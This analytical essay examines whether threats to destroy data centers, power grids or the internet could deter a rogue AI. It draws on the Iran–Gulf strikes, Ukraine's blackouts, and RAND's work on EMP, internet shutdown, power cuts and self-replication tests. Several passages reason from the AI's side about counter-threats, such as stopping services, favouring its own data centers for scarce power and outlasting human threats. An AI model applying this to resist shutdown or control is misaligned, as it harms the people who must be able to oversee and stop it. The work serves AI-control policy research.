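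In Thompson's game, people would carry out their threat if they would lose 60 by letting the AI go further and 40 by destroying its data centers. But if the AI responded by stopping services that it ran on other machines, they would lose another 30, for a total of 70, so they would hold back. Threatening to stop services that ran only in the destroyed data centers would add nothing, since those would stop anyway. The AI's threat would be strongest if it ran many services on machines out of people's reach.

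The AI's threat to stop services if attacked would also have a credibility problem. Once people had destroyed its data centers, stopping the remaining services would not restore them, and the AI might lose income or the cooperation of people who still worked for it. It could make the threat more credible by arranging in advance for services to stop automatically after an attack, or it might carry out the threat anyway to discourage further attacks.

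An AI would have one advantage over the people threatening it, because it could demonstrate its power by stopping a payment system for an hour and then turning it back on. People could also shut down data centers temporarily, but if they destroyed the buildings, restoring them could take most of a year or longer, judging by the Gulf strikes.

An AI could also limit the stoppage to particular governments. Ghalibaf's warning was meant to separate Gulf states from the American companies they host by making it dangerous to cooperate with them. An AI might similarly cut off countries that joined the threat against it and keep serving the rest, which would give each country a reason to stay out and leave the threat to others.

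People could weaken the counter-threat by keeping ways to run essential services without the AI. The Amazon customers who recovered had copies or could still reach their data, but a copy in another country would be of little use if the same AI controlled it. People would need software that the AI could not alter and staff who could work without the AI. These preparations would also make the original threat easier to believe, because destroying the AI's data centers would do people less harm.

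### The five conditions in the Gulf case

The weakest part of Iran's threat against American AI is that the United States does not depend heavily on data centers in the Gulf. The International Energy Agency expects the United States to have about half of the global data center market by 2030, although Rezaei said "the heart of the US economy" now lay under Iran's feet. The Gulf states depend more on the sites, because they hope AI will help them rely less on oil.

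Iran showed that it could reach data centers, though defenders intercepted the vast majority of the missiles and drones it fired at the UAE and Bahrain. Andreas Krieg of King's College London takes Rezaei's threat seriously but distinguishes causing significant disruption from systematically destroying the region's digital infrastructure (Al Jazeera report, republished by the Dominican Republic Post as *Iran threatens Gulf data centres*, 2026).

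Iran's threats to attack data centers are easy to believe because it has attacked them before. Further attacks would risk retaliation and worse relations with its neighbors, but they would not destroy its own economy's computers. People threatening data centers that they shared with an AI would not have this advantage.

Iran gave those it threatened little assurance that they could avoid attack by complying. It justified its strikes by the American military's actions, which a Gulf bank or a cloud customer could not change. Ghalibaf did tell Gulf governments what to do to avoid punishment, but complying would have meant abandoning much of their AI strategy. Many of those threatened looked for protection instead. An AI that saw no acceptable way to make itself safe by holding back would have the same reason to harden its sites and spread out.

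A threat to destroy data centers can also weaken over time, as the target spreads out its buildings or moves its software. Seven months after the strikes, the UAE was still only considering a more dispersed campus, which would take years to build. Software can move much faster, and some of Amazon's customers moved theirs within days, so people threatening an AI's data centers might have far less time than Iran did before the threat lost its force.

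## Attacks on Ukraine's power grid and the human cost of long blackouts

Iran's strikes disabled a few buildings, but Russia has been attacking Ukraine's entire electricity system since October 2022. Ukraine's experience shows how people suffer when much of their grid is destroyed, and whether that suffering makes a government give in. Both questions matter for a scorched-earth threat, since destroying the grid would probably hurt people more directly than destroying data centers or chip plants.

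### How much capacity Ukraine lost

Before 2022, Ukraine had about 38 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity that operators could call on when needed, according to *Ukraine's Energy Security* (2025), a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA). It lost half of that in the first year of the war, including plants that Russian troops occupied. The table shows the capacity from then on. Its last two rows use Ukrainian government figures, which may not cover exactly the same plants as the other rows.

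| When | Available capacity (GW) |
|---|---|
| Before 2022 | 38 |
| After the first year of the war | 19 |
| After the attacks of spring 2024 | 12 |
| Before the winter of 2024–25 | 15 |
| Before the winter of 2025–26 (expected) | 17.6 |
| Mid-January 2026 | 11 |

Demand reached 18 GW in mid-January 2026, and the system could meet only about 60 percent of it. Imports help, but RBC-Ukraine reported in November 2026 that the lines from Europe can carry at most 2.45 GW to Ukraine and Moldova together.

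Crews can often reconnect homes quickly. DTEK, Ukraine's largest private energy company, restored power to nearly 8 million households in November 2026 alone, according to UA.News' *Analysts say Ukraine will face an electricity shortage this winter* (2026). Rebuilding power plants takes much longer. The research project Green Deal Ukraїna (2026) found that repairs returned about 1.4 GW to service between December 2025 and January 2026. At that pace, closing the 7 GW gap would take five months, even if attacks stopped and the harder repairs went just as quickly.

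Drones severely damaged the Trypilska power plant in September 2025, soon after workers had rebuilt it from its destruction the year before. Ukraine's energy minister says Russia also strikes the repair crews (Vivdych, 2026, *Fix it, get hit again*). People interviewed for a Green Deal Ukraїna study estimated a staff shortage of 25 to 30 percent at critical sites (Interfax-Ukraine, *РФ станом на лютий 2026р здійснила майже 5,8 тис. атак на енергосистему*).

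### Living with the outages

Ukrainian households went without electricity for 1,951 hours in 2025, according to the IEA's *Energy System Resilience*. That averages more than five hours a day, but the cuts were much longer in winter. In January 2026 some areas, including Kyiv, had no power for 17 hours or more a day.

The blackouts also cut off water in tall buildings, disrupted healthcare and closed schools, according to the UN Human Rights Office's *Attacks against Ukraine’s energy infrastructure and update on the human rights situation* (2026). Most urban homes get their heat from central plants, which Russia also attacked. Hundreds of thousands of people lost heating, many of them for weeks, while temperatures fell below -20°C. UN News (2024) reported that earlier attacks had affected phone service, internet access and public transport. One person interviewed for Amnesty International's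 *Mine is half-trouble only* kept warm by heating a brick on a gas stove.

Long outages returned the next winter, lasting up to 16 hours a day in some regions in late November 2026, LB.ua reported, citing the grid operator Ukrenergo. The Ukrainian think tank DiXi Group expects the country to fall short of power in 8 percent of hours between November and March if the weather is mild and Russia destroys no more major plants. If the attacks intensify, it expects shortages in 68 percent of hours.

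Ukraine never lost its whole grid for long. Operators rationed the remaining power, restoring hospitals, water and heating first and limiting how much factories could use. If a scorched-earth threat were carried out in full, operators would have no power left to ration.

### Whether the attacks won concessions

*Ukraine's Energy System Survived Winter, but the Political Risks Are Still Ahead*, a 2026 analysis, says that the Russian strikes of 2022 and 2023 were meant to lower morale and push Ukraine's leaders to capitulate. It argues that Russia at first hit parts of the grid that were fairly easy to repair and spared generating capacity, although the IEA's chronology lists power plants among the targets from October 2022. Ukraine did not capitulate, and the much worse winter of 2025–26 caused no direct political crisis. A pause on energy strikes took effect in spring 2025 but did not commit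 Ukraine to any of Russia's war aims. Ukraine's energy ministry counted more than 3,100 disruptions from Russian attacks between March and September of that year.

Russia may have other aims besides forcing concessions. Its defense ministry said in November 2026 that the sites Russia had just hit supplied arms factories and the army, according to Fakti.bg's *Russia launches massive strikes on energy facilities in Ukraine*. If the strikes slow Ukrainian arms production, they could help Russia without changing any Ukrainian leader's mind.

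The political scientist Robert Pape would have predicted the lack of concessions. In *Bombing to Win* (1996) he examined more than thirty air campaigns from 1917 to 1991 and found that punishing civilians rarely makes a government give in. He describes the value of continued resistance as:

R = B × p(B) - C × p(C)

B is what the government would gain by resisting successfully, p(B) is its chance of success, C is the harm it would suffer by resisting, and p(C) is the chance of suffering that harm. The government concedes when R falls below zero. Suppose success is worth 100 and the government thinks its chance of success is 50 percent. If bombing is certain to do harm worth 30, R falls from 50 to 20 and the government fights on. If defeats on the battlefield then reduce its chance of success to 20 percent, R falls to -10 and it concedes. Pape found that campaigns succeed much more often when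 they undermine the other side's military strategy in this way.

He argues that punishment fails because governments will bear heavy losses for their territory and can ration and evacuate, and because bombed civilians tend to blame the attacker. He makes an exception for nuclear weapons, which can do more harm than almost any government would accept.

Kosovo is the usual counterexample. In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, hitting its power grid and other targets, and President Slobodan Milošević withdrew his forces from Kosovo. Stephen Hosmer of RAND argued in 2001 that Milošević gave in mainly because he expected even heavier bombing of the country's infrastructure. Other analysts give more weight to Russia's withdrawal of support and the prospect of a ground invasion. NATO had also softened some of its terms, which made it easier for him to concede.

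### Forcing a change and preventing one

Russia's campaign was an attempt at what Schelling called compellence, making someone do something. This is usually harder than deterrence because a government that gives in has to retreat in public, while one that is deterred can stay where it is and say it never planned to move.

Once a power plant has been destroyed, its loss gives the victim no further reason to concede, because conceding will not bring it back. Only the prospect of further damage or of relief can give the victim a reason. Each strike also leaves less to threaten, whereas a deterrent threat that has not been carried out leaves every target intact.

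Pape's record is weak evidence of how often threats work, because a threat that prevents an attack leaves no bombing campaign to study. The record becomes relevant if a threat fails. People who had carried out a scorched-earth threat against an AI would be in a position like Russia's, hoping that further destruction would make the AI give up what it had taken. Some of the reasons Pape gives for why countries endure bombing might not apply to an AI, which need not feel national pride or anger. But an AI that still expected to win would have the same reason to endure the damage. It would be safer to count on the destruction to weaken the AI than to make it surrender.

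Ukraine's endurance may also be a poor guide to how long other people would put up with a blackout. Ukrainians could blame Russia, but if a government blacked out its own cities to stop an AI, many of its citizens would blame the government, especially if they did not believe the AI was dangerous.

### Deaths in shorter blackouts

The UN Human Rights Office counted 1,272 civilians killed in Ukraine between December 2025 and May 2026 (*UN report details increase in civilian deaths*, 2026). The figure covers deaths from the fighting and does not show how many people died because their heating, water or medical equipment stopped working. Such deaths are easier to measure after a short blackout in peacetime.

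In February 2021 a winter storm caused power plants and gas supplies in Texas to fail. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost electricity, some for as long as four days. The Texas health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm, including 161 from extreme cold, 25 from existing illnesses that the storm made worse, and 19 from carbon monoxide poisoning, a risk when people burn fuel indoors to keep warm. Some of the others died in traffic accidents caused more by ice than by the power cuts.

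Counts like this depend on someone recognizing the cause of each death. An analyst can instead compare all the deaths in a period with the number expected from earlier years. BuzzFeed News did so in May 2021 and estimated that about 700 more people than usual had died in the worst week, with a range of 426 to 978, when the official count was 151. Many of the uncounted deaths were probably of people with heart disease, diabetes or other conditions, whose death certificates did not mention the storm. The estimate cannot separate the effects of the blackout from those of the cold itself, and the Covid pandemic made the expected number of deaths harder to estimate.

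The warm-weather blackout of August 2003 in New York City also killed more people than was obvious at first. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that it caused about 90 excess deaths, most of them from disease.

### The claim that 90 percent of Americans would die

Warnings about the American grid often include the claim that a year without electricity could kill up to 90 percent of the population. The claim goes back to a congressional hearing in July 2008 on electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a high-altitude nuclear explosion that can damage electrical equipment. Representative Roscoe Bartlett had read the manuscript of *One Second After*, a novel by William Forstchen in which such an attack leaves about a tenth of Americans alive a year later. He asked William Graham, who chaired a commission that Congress had set up to study the danger, whether that outcome was realistic.

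Graham answered that the 90 percent figure was in the right range, but noted that nobody had experience of a country of 300 million people losing its infrastructure. He reasoned that about 30 million people could survive in a basically rural economy. The United States had roughly that many people in 1860. Peter Pry, who had worked for the commission, later repeated the figure in testimony to Congress. The commission's own 2008 report on infrastructure warned that many people might die but did not give that estimate.

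The number therefore comes from a novel and an expert's quick comparison with the nineteenth century. No published model of food, water and disease supports it. The comparison assumes that the whole country loses power, nobody restores a useful part of the supply within a year, and little help arrives from abroad. Ukraine's crews restored power to many places within days, even under fire, and its neighbors sent electricity and equipment.

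About 700 excess deaths among 29 million Texans in a week is 24 per million. At that rate, a year-long blackout would kill about one person in 800, or 0.13 percent. A year without power would be far deadlier than that, because stores of food, fuel and medicine would run out and water treatment would stop. Those effects hardly had time to begin in Texas, and they would have to cause nearly all of the deaths in the 90 percent claim. Millions of deaths in a year-long national blackout are plausible, but there is no good basis for a precise figure.

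A threat to destroy the grid becomes less credible as the expected death toll rises. If destroying the grid would kill 90 percent of the population, almost nothing short of extinction would be worse, so by the logic of Thompson's game an AI could take a great deal without provoking the attack. Exaggerating the toll to show seriousness would make the threat harder to believe.

### Replacing transformers

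How long a blackout lasted would depend partly on how quickly utilities could replace large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity for long-distance transmission and local distribution. They can weigh hundreds of tons, and manufacturers build many of them to order. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US president, reported in June 2024 that buyers waited 120 weeks on average for a transformer, up from about 50 weeks in 2021. For large ones, the wait ranged from 80 to 210 weeks. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait in mid-2025 at 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the type that connects power plants to the grid.

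Those waiting times are for peacetime, when utilities order in advance and the factories have electricity. After widespread destruction, many countries might order at once, and some of the factories would be without power. Some places could wait less, because utilities keep spares and can move transformers from less important sites. The IEA recommends that countries agree on standard designs and stockpile equipment built to them, since Ukraine's experience has shown that compatible parts make repairs much faster. A country with such a stockpile would lose less by carrying out a threat to destroy the grid, but an AI with human helpers could use the same stockpile to restore its own supply.

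### Data centers with their own power

Homes, water utilities and food shops mostly depend on the public grid. Hospitals have generators, but under American accreditation rules they need to plan for only 96 hours without outside help. Data centers normally have diesel generators too, with enough fuel on site for one to several days.

More data centers are also getting their own power plants, mainly because a grid connection can take years. xAI installed dozens of gas turbines at its Memphis data center so that it could start work before the grid could fully supply it. Early in 2026 Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, counted 46 planned or partly built American data centers that were meant to generate their own power. Their combined capacity was 56 GW, about 30 percent of the data center capacity then planned in the country. Many of these projects may never be finished, and those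 that are may also keep a grid connection.

On-site turbines still need gas. In Texas in 2021, power cuts shut down some of the equipment that produced and moved gas, which left power plants short of fuel. A data center at the end of a pipeline could fail in the same way, though it might store fuel or have backup generators.

If 30 percent of an AI's computing capacity could run without the grid, its surviving share after a grid attack would be at least 0.3. For the AI with E = 60 in the earlier formula, the required chance of destruction would then be 57 percent, and would rise as more of its sites got their own power.

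### Who would run out of power first

The timetable below is a rough inference from the cases above, and assumes that the public grid fails completely.

| Time since the grid failed | People | Data center with diesel generators | Data center with its own gas turbines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | Lights, elevators and heating stop, and water fails in tall buildings | Running | Running |
| Days | Phones and water treatment fail, food spoils, and hospitals run short of fuel | Stops unless it gets more fuel | Running if gas still arrives |
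| Weeks | Shortages of food, clean water and medicine spread | Probably stopped | Running if gas still arrives, with growing problems of staffing and repair |

In most places people would suffer within hours, while an AI might not lose much capacity for days. It would lose capacity sooner if its data centers had no fuel contracts, if people could keep fuel trucks away from them, or if the grid's failure cut communications between its sites. The people operating its data centers would also be living through the blackout and might leave to look after their families.

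Partly destroying the power grid might not harm the AI at all. American data centers used about 4.4 percent of the country's electricity in 2023. Suppose an attack left the grid able to meet 61 percent of demand, as in Ukraine in January 2026. If data centers had priority, they could run normally and everyone else would get about 59 percent of what they needed. The AI would lose no power until more than 95 percent of the supply was gone. In Ukraine, hospitals and waterworks came first because people decided who got the remaining electricity. An AI that controlled the grid's software, or had bribed or threatened its operators, could put its data centers first.

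Cutting only the power lines to the data centers would harm people far less than destroying the grid. They would lose the services running there but keep their water and heating, and they could reconnect the sites if the AI backed down. The threat would therefore be much easier to believe. It would work only where people knew which sites the AI was using, controlled the switches themselves and could stop the sites from generating their own power. As more data centers build their own power plants, a power cut will be enough in fewer places.

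## RAND's assessment of global measures against a rogue AI

An AI with copies in many countries could survive the loss of any one country's power grid. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, RAND scientist Vermeer (2025) examined measures that might reach such an AI everywhere at once and concluded that none was likely to work reliably. He considered only what would happen if people used these measures, not whether threatening to use them could deter an AI.

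### The scenario and what it leaves out

Vermeer calls an AI rogue if it operates outside human control and in ways its developers and users did not intend. He considers only the most extreme case, in which the AI has spread around the world or soon will, and someone has determined that it poses an imminent and catastrophic risk to people and to the survival of the American government. The AI in this case can act through machines as well as computers and function without human maintainers.

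An AI that has only partly taken over still needs people to supply and repair its machines. Destroying infrastructure would therefore hurt it more than it would hurt the AI Vermeer considers. Some of his doubts about effectiveness apply less strongly in this case, but his warnings about the harm to people apply in full.

He chose measures that could have worldwide reach and that the United States could carry out alone at short notice. That ruled out cutting power to particular data centers or isolating parts of a network. He also left out military strikes on power plants and data centers, because a brief look suggested they would be hard to carry out globally. The paper does not cover ways to deter, coerce or persuade the AI either, although he thinks they would probably be critical to an overall strategy.

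Most of the paper is about a nuclear electromagnetic pulse and a shutdown of the internet. Vermeer also discusses specialized AI programs that would fight the rogue one. He thinks these are more likely to work, but speculative and possibly hard to control. In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI*, he said that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

### A nuclear pulse from space

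A nuclear weapon that explodes in space produces an electromagnetic pulse, which causes sudden high voltages in wires on the ground. These voltages can disrupt or destroy electronics. Long wires pick up more energy, so equipment attached to long cables is more vulnerable. A slower part of the pulse can also cause catastrophic damage to power lines and grid equipment.

Buildings give considerable protection from the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field inside about tenfold, and concrete and masonry weaken it less. Vermeer thinks that large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. Many devices also have some built-in protection against static electricity, though the amount varies widely. He concludes that nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off. An American nuclear test in space damaged some electrical equipment in Hawaii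 in 1962, but it is a poor guide to how a pulse would affect modern electronics.

Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometers, roughly the area of South Korea. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. They would have to be staggered, because the atmosphere needs an unknown amount of time to recover after each one. The delays could give the AI and other governments time to react.

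The power grid has long wires and is mostly outdoors, while an AI's machines are indoors. Vermeer notes that damage to the grid could still cut off the AI's electricity. But a long blackout might harm people sooner and more certainly than it would harm the AI.

### Four assumptions

Vermeer finds that a pulse would be a viable option only if all of the following were true:

- It would do enough damage to the equipment on which the AI depends.
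- The United States would have enough suitable weapons and the means to deliver them.
- It would harm the AI's ability to achieve its aims more than it harmed people's efforts to survive.
- It would be unlikely to provoke other countries into a massive nuclear counterattack.

He thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four would hold, especially if the effect had to be global. He assumes that the United States would have enough weapons for a small number of known sites, such as all of one country's data centers, but a worldwide effect would probably take hundreds. If people knew which sites mattered, cutting the power there would probably be better, because it would cause less damage and carry less risk of war. A pulse would therefore be most useful when people did not know where the AI was, which is also when it would take the most explosions.

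### Harm to the AI against harm to people

The AI might survive in shielded robots or restore itself from backups. People would then have crippled the computers, communications and power supply they needed to fight it, and it might go on to win. Vermeer's test is therefore harder to pass than the one in Thompson's game, where people only compare what they would lose by punishing the AI with what they would lose by doing nothing.

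A simple calculation, which is not Vermeer's, combines the two tests. It assumes that complete defeat by the AI is a loss of 100 and that using the pulse and then winning is a loss of 30. If people do nothing and the AI has a 90 percent chance of winning, their expected loss is 90. If they use the pulse and the AI's chance falls to p, their expected loss is 100p + 30(1 - p), which is smaller than 90 only if p is below 86 percent. The table gives the corresponding limit for other cases, including one in which using the pulse and then winning is a loss of 60.

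| AI's chance of winning if people do nothing | Highest chance after the pulse that makes it worthwhile, if it costs people 30 | The same, if it costs people 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 75% |
| 70% | 57% | 25% |
| 50% | 29% | never worthwhile |
| 25% | never worthwhile | never worthwhile |

If the AI's chance of winning is only 25 percent, people should not use the pulse even if it would certainly destroy the AI. The threat becomes believable only when the AI is close to winning, and by then it may have copies in so many places that the pulse would barely reduce its chances. An AI that understood this could advance a long way before it had to take the threat seriously.

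An electromagnetic pulse could also raise the AI's chance of winning if it damaged people's ability to respond more than it damaged the AI. Using one would then be a mistake, however little other harm it did. Governments could make this outcome less likely by shielding their own communications and storing spare equipment in advance, provided the AI could not take over that equipment.

### How other nuclear powers would respond

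The United States would be using its nuclear weapons to disable other countries' infrastructure. Vermeer writes that unless it communicated with other countries and gave some credible sign of its intentions, this would look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike. He expects it would provoke nuclear retaliation, even from partner nations. He chose the pulse partly because one country could use it quickly and alone, but acting alone would also make retaliation more likely.

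Governments could talk beforehand. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) argues that cooperation will need a deliberate diplomatic effort. It suggests this effort could build on the November 2024 agreement between American and Chinese leaders that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Accepting American nuclear explosions above its territory would require far more of China than that agreement does.

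Governments might find it easier to agree that each would disable infrastructure in its own country, without nuclear weapons. Nobody would mistake this for an attack, and each government would be making a scorched-earth threat in the original sense. But the AI could take refuge in any country whose government failed to act, and that government would keep its economy while the others wrecked theirs.

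An AI that had entered government networks could also interfere with these arrangements, for example by forging a warning of an American attack or leaking a genuine plan to a government that had not heard of it. Even if nobody retaliated, fear of retaliation would give American leaders another reason to hesitate.

### Shutting down the internet

A shutdown would aim to keep a rogue AI from copying itself to new machines and to stop its existing copies from coordinating. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months, according to AP's *Worries about AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenario* (2026). Researchers who spoke to AP disagreed about how to interpret incidents that summer in which agents had gained unauthorized internet access, and some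 said the agents had only been following instructions in badly secured tests.

The internet has no central switch. Companies in many countries direct its traffic, and Vermeer says the American government would need to control nearly all the largest ones at once to shut it down. Disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses would hinder people more than a capable AI, which could use the addresses directly.

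Disconnecting the physical links would be more thorough, but there are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables and more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet. Satellites and companies' private lines would remain. Vermeer estimates that disconnecting the exchange points would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and near-unanimous international agreement. He expects that even if this succeeded, it would probably slow global traffic without stopping it.

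Banks, emergency services, traffic control, armed forces and the control systems of power and water plants all use the internet. In 2024 a faulty software update from one cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and government offices around the world, even though the internet kept working. Vermeer expects an unprepared shutdown to cause massive economic harm. A shutdown would also only contain the AI, and people would still have to find and remove its copies without the internet to coordinate their work.

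As a threat, a shutdown has some advantages over a pulse. People could reverse it if the AI backed down, and it would be much less likely to start a nuclear war. They could also disconnect one country for an hour to show that they could carry out the threat and withstand the harm. The AI would lose access to its bank accounts, customers and hired workers for as long as the shutdown lasted. But copies with electricity would keep running, and an AI that had prepared its own links could keep coordinating while its opponents could not.

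### Cutting the power to one site

Vermeer suggests that authorities who can identify the right sites should prefer a local power cut. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examine how American officials would carry one out. They conclude that neither federal nor state authorities could legally do it quickly. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court.

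RAND places cutting the power last in a sequence of six responses, after steps such as having the developer shut down the model or the operator shut down the building, because it is the least precise and most costly. It may also fail, since data centers in two recent cases lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Running a model takes far less computing than training one, so an escaped AI could use smaller and less visible sites than those where developers build models.

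In RAND's main example, an AI agent running on leased machines breaks into a few hundred organizations while sending its operator false records that show nothing wrong. RAND focuses on a moderately dangerous AI and accepts that officials might quickly set legal obstacles aside in an emergency that threatened civilization. An AI that took partial control in small steps might never cause such an emergency. RAND also leaves out AI agents that can restart elsewhere faster than officials can act, and a power cut is unlikely to work against them.

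An AI threatened with a power cut might therefore expect litigation to delay the cut for months and generators to keep the building running. A law that settled in advance who could order the cut and who would carry it out would make the threat more credible with little burden on the public. Colgan and colleagues say that current proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision.

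### Whether an unusable measure could still deter

Vermeer's verdict on the pulse leaves open whether threatening one could work. People would need to be fairly sure that a pulse would do more good than harm before using it, whereas an AI would be deterred if it merely thought the risk of provoking them too great. If the AI believes that a pulse is equally likely to leave it with a tenth or nine tenths of what it values, and cares only about the average outcome, it will treat the surviving share as a half. By the earlier formula, the AI with E = 95, which gets nearly everything it wants by holding back, is then deterred if it puts the chance of a pulse above 10 percent. For the AI with E = 60, the threshold is 80 percent.

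Vermeer's four assumptions help estimate how likely the AI would think a pulse is. If people would act only when convinced of all four, and the AI sees an independent 80 percent chance of convincing them of each, it would put the chance of a pulse at about 41 percent. That would deter the AI with E = 95 but not the one with E = 60. Eighty percent is generous, given Vermeer's doubts. At 50 percent each, the chance of a pulse would be about 6 percent, too low to deter either AI. The AI could also read his paper, which gives it good reason to doubt that any government would go ahead.

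An automatic response would raise the odds, but a false alarm could then start the nuclear war that Vermeer fears, and the AI might learn to cause false alarms.

The danger of retaliation could also strengthen the threat. A partly victorious AI would still depend on power stations and factories, so it would probably lose much of what it had in a general nuclear war. If it believed that even a limited response might escalate to one, that risk would add to the deterrent. Thomas Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance." But a nuclear war might also kill most of the people who made the threat, which would make them less willing to carry it out. An AI that could function without human industry would have less to fear from such a war than they would.

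*Non technical strategies for confronting a human level AI*, an online essay, comes closer to the question that Vermeer leaves out, because it treats kill switches as leverage. In its scenario, an AI has fled its developers because it thinks designing a more capable successor that might not share its goals is too risky. If an AI held back from improving itself for that reason, people would keep their leverage over it longer than over an AI whose abilities were growing quickly.

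### Uncertainty about who is attacking

People would also have to recognize that an AI had crossed the line. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that tested how officials might respond to a rogue AI before they knew what it was. Vermeer was one of the researchers. The exercise ran four times from the spring of 2025, with ten to 16 people in each group. Current and former officials and policy analysts played members of the National Security Council, which advises the American president.

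The groups first learned of a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks had occurred abroad, and nobody knew who was responsible. The second part was set a week later. Investigators had confirmed that AI agents carried out the attack on their own, and the agents were spreading around the world and taking over factories for reasons nobody understood.

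Players wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected. If China had attacked, they saw an act of war that called for a forceful response, including steps to prevent a Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. If an AI had done it, they wanted China's urgent help in locking down networks. They doubted that the United States could do both at once. They agreed on some steps that made sense in either case, such as strengthening critical infrastructure defenses and isolating data centers the attacker might have entered.

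The groups turned to attacking the AI only in the second part, once they knew they faced one. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. The script set the week's wait, so the exercise does not measure how long a real investigation would take. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report describes seven later games in which China secretly stirred up unrest and attacked AI infrastructure, and players struggled to identify the attacker and choose a response in time. Recognizing an AI could be even harder if it imitated a known government's methods or had compromised the investigators' computers.

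Disabling other countries' infrastructure would be especially dangerous at this stage. If American and Chinese leaders suspected each other, each government would probably interpret an electromagnetic pulse, or even an internet shutdown, as the other's next attack. The players wanted a back channel to China for such a crisis, and some wanted communications that a rogue AI could not have compromised.

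Uncertainty about the attacker would weaken a threat in two ways. If people had only an even chance of identifying the AI in time, the 41 percent in the earlier example would fall to about 20 percent. People might also blame the AI for someone else's attack. If the AI with E = 95 saw a one-in-ten chance that they would strike it by mistake while it held back, deterring it would take almost a 20 percent chance of a pulse, up from 10 percent. Even the AI with the most to gain from holding back would then have little reason to do so.

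In the exercise, the AI agents did not communicate with anyone, and players asked for help understanding the agents' motives and finding a way to talk to them. To threaten the agents, the players would have needed to tell them what they must not do and what would happen if they refrained.

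## Whether copies of an AI would survive the destruction of data centers

An AI continues to exist as long as a copy of its weights is stored somewhere, but its capacity to think and act depends on having many chips. Weights are far easier to copy and hide than chips, so destroying data centers could remove nearly all of that capacity while the weights survived on a drive that nobody found.

### Storing an AI and running one

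A model with one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, takes up about one terabyte (TB) if each parameter is stored in one byte. The file fits on one ordinary drive, but to run the model at a useful speed, chips have to hold the weights in their own fast memory. A server with eight AI chips of 141 gigabytes (GB) each has 1,128 GB, which is enough for one running copy and leaves about 128 GB for the text it is working on. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the AI safety group Palisade Research with a smaller model that ran on two chips with 80 GB each. Its 122 billion parameters take up about 119 GB, also close to one byte each.

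An AI's weights do nothing by themselves. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines a complete replica as the weights plus the application code and the software environment they run in. A copy stored on a disconnected drive is therefore harmless until a person or a running copy installs it on suitable machines.

The table shows how many copies of the trillion-parameter model different numbers of 141 GB chips could run. The figures for a large cluster and for the world are round numbers chosen to show scale.

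| Chips | Running copies |
|---|---|
| One server (8) | 1 |
| 100 servers (800) | 100 |
| A very large cluster (200,000) | 25,000 |
| The world (10 million) | 1.25 million |

The amount of work an AI can do depends on its chips. If people destroyed 99.9 percent of the world's chips, the rest could run at most 1,250 copies, even if the AI's weights survived on a million drives. A copy is not equivalent to one worker, though, because a server can work on several tasks at once.

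### What the AI would count as a loss

Suppose the AI runs 10,000 copies on 80,000 chips, and people destroy all except 800 that they fail to find. The AI then runs 100 copies. Its surviving share depends on what it values. The next table shows this share for two of the AIs from the first section, and its last two columns give the chance of destruction needed to deter each one.

| What the AI values | Surviving share | If E = 60 | If E = 95 |
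|---|---|---|---|
| Having a stored copy somewhere | 1 | no threat works | no threat works |
| Its size in the long run, with a 40% chance of regaining all of it | 0.4 | 67% | 8% |
| The number of copies it is running now | 0.01 | 40% | 5% |

If an AI cared only about having a stored copy of itself, it would have little reason to disable human armed forces once it had hidden a few drives, except to stop people from hunting for the drives. A credible promise to leave some copies alone might therefore restrain it better than any threat.

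Few AIs are likely to want survival only for its own sake. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that self-preservation and the pursuit of power would probably emerge as subgoals whatever goal an AI started with. An AI that wanted to survive in order to do something else would need chips to do it. The paper also lists the ability to run many instances in parallel among the advantages that could make an AI superhuman, and an AI that lost 99 percent of its chips would lose 99 percent of that advantage.

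### Tests of self-replication

An AI could scatter stored copies of itself with little more than an internet connection. Getting copies to run on other people's machines is harder, and researchers have been testing whether AI systems can do it since 2023. That year, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, found that the agents it tested could complete only the easiest of 12 relevant tasks.

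Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five models on RepliBench, their benchmark for self-replication, and found that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, has since given success rates on 11 RepliBench evaluations. The best model from early 2023 scored below 5 percent, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60 percent.

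AISI cautions that the tasks are simplified and that models are "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". The models it tested were best at obtaining money and compute. They struggled to install themselves on that compute and keep access to it, the abilities that scattered copies would need most after an attack. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), a separate benchmark, also reported "significant obstacles" to lasting self-replication. AISI had seen no model try to replicate without being told to.

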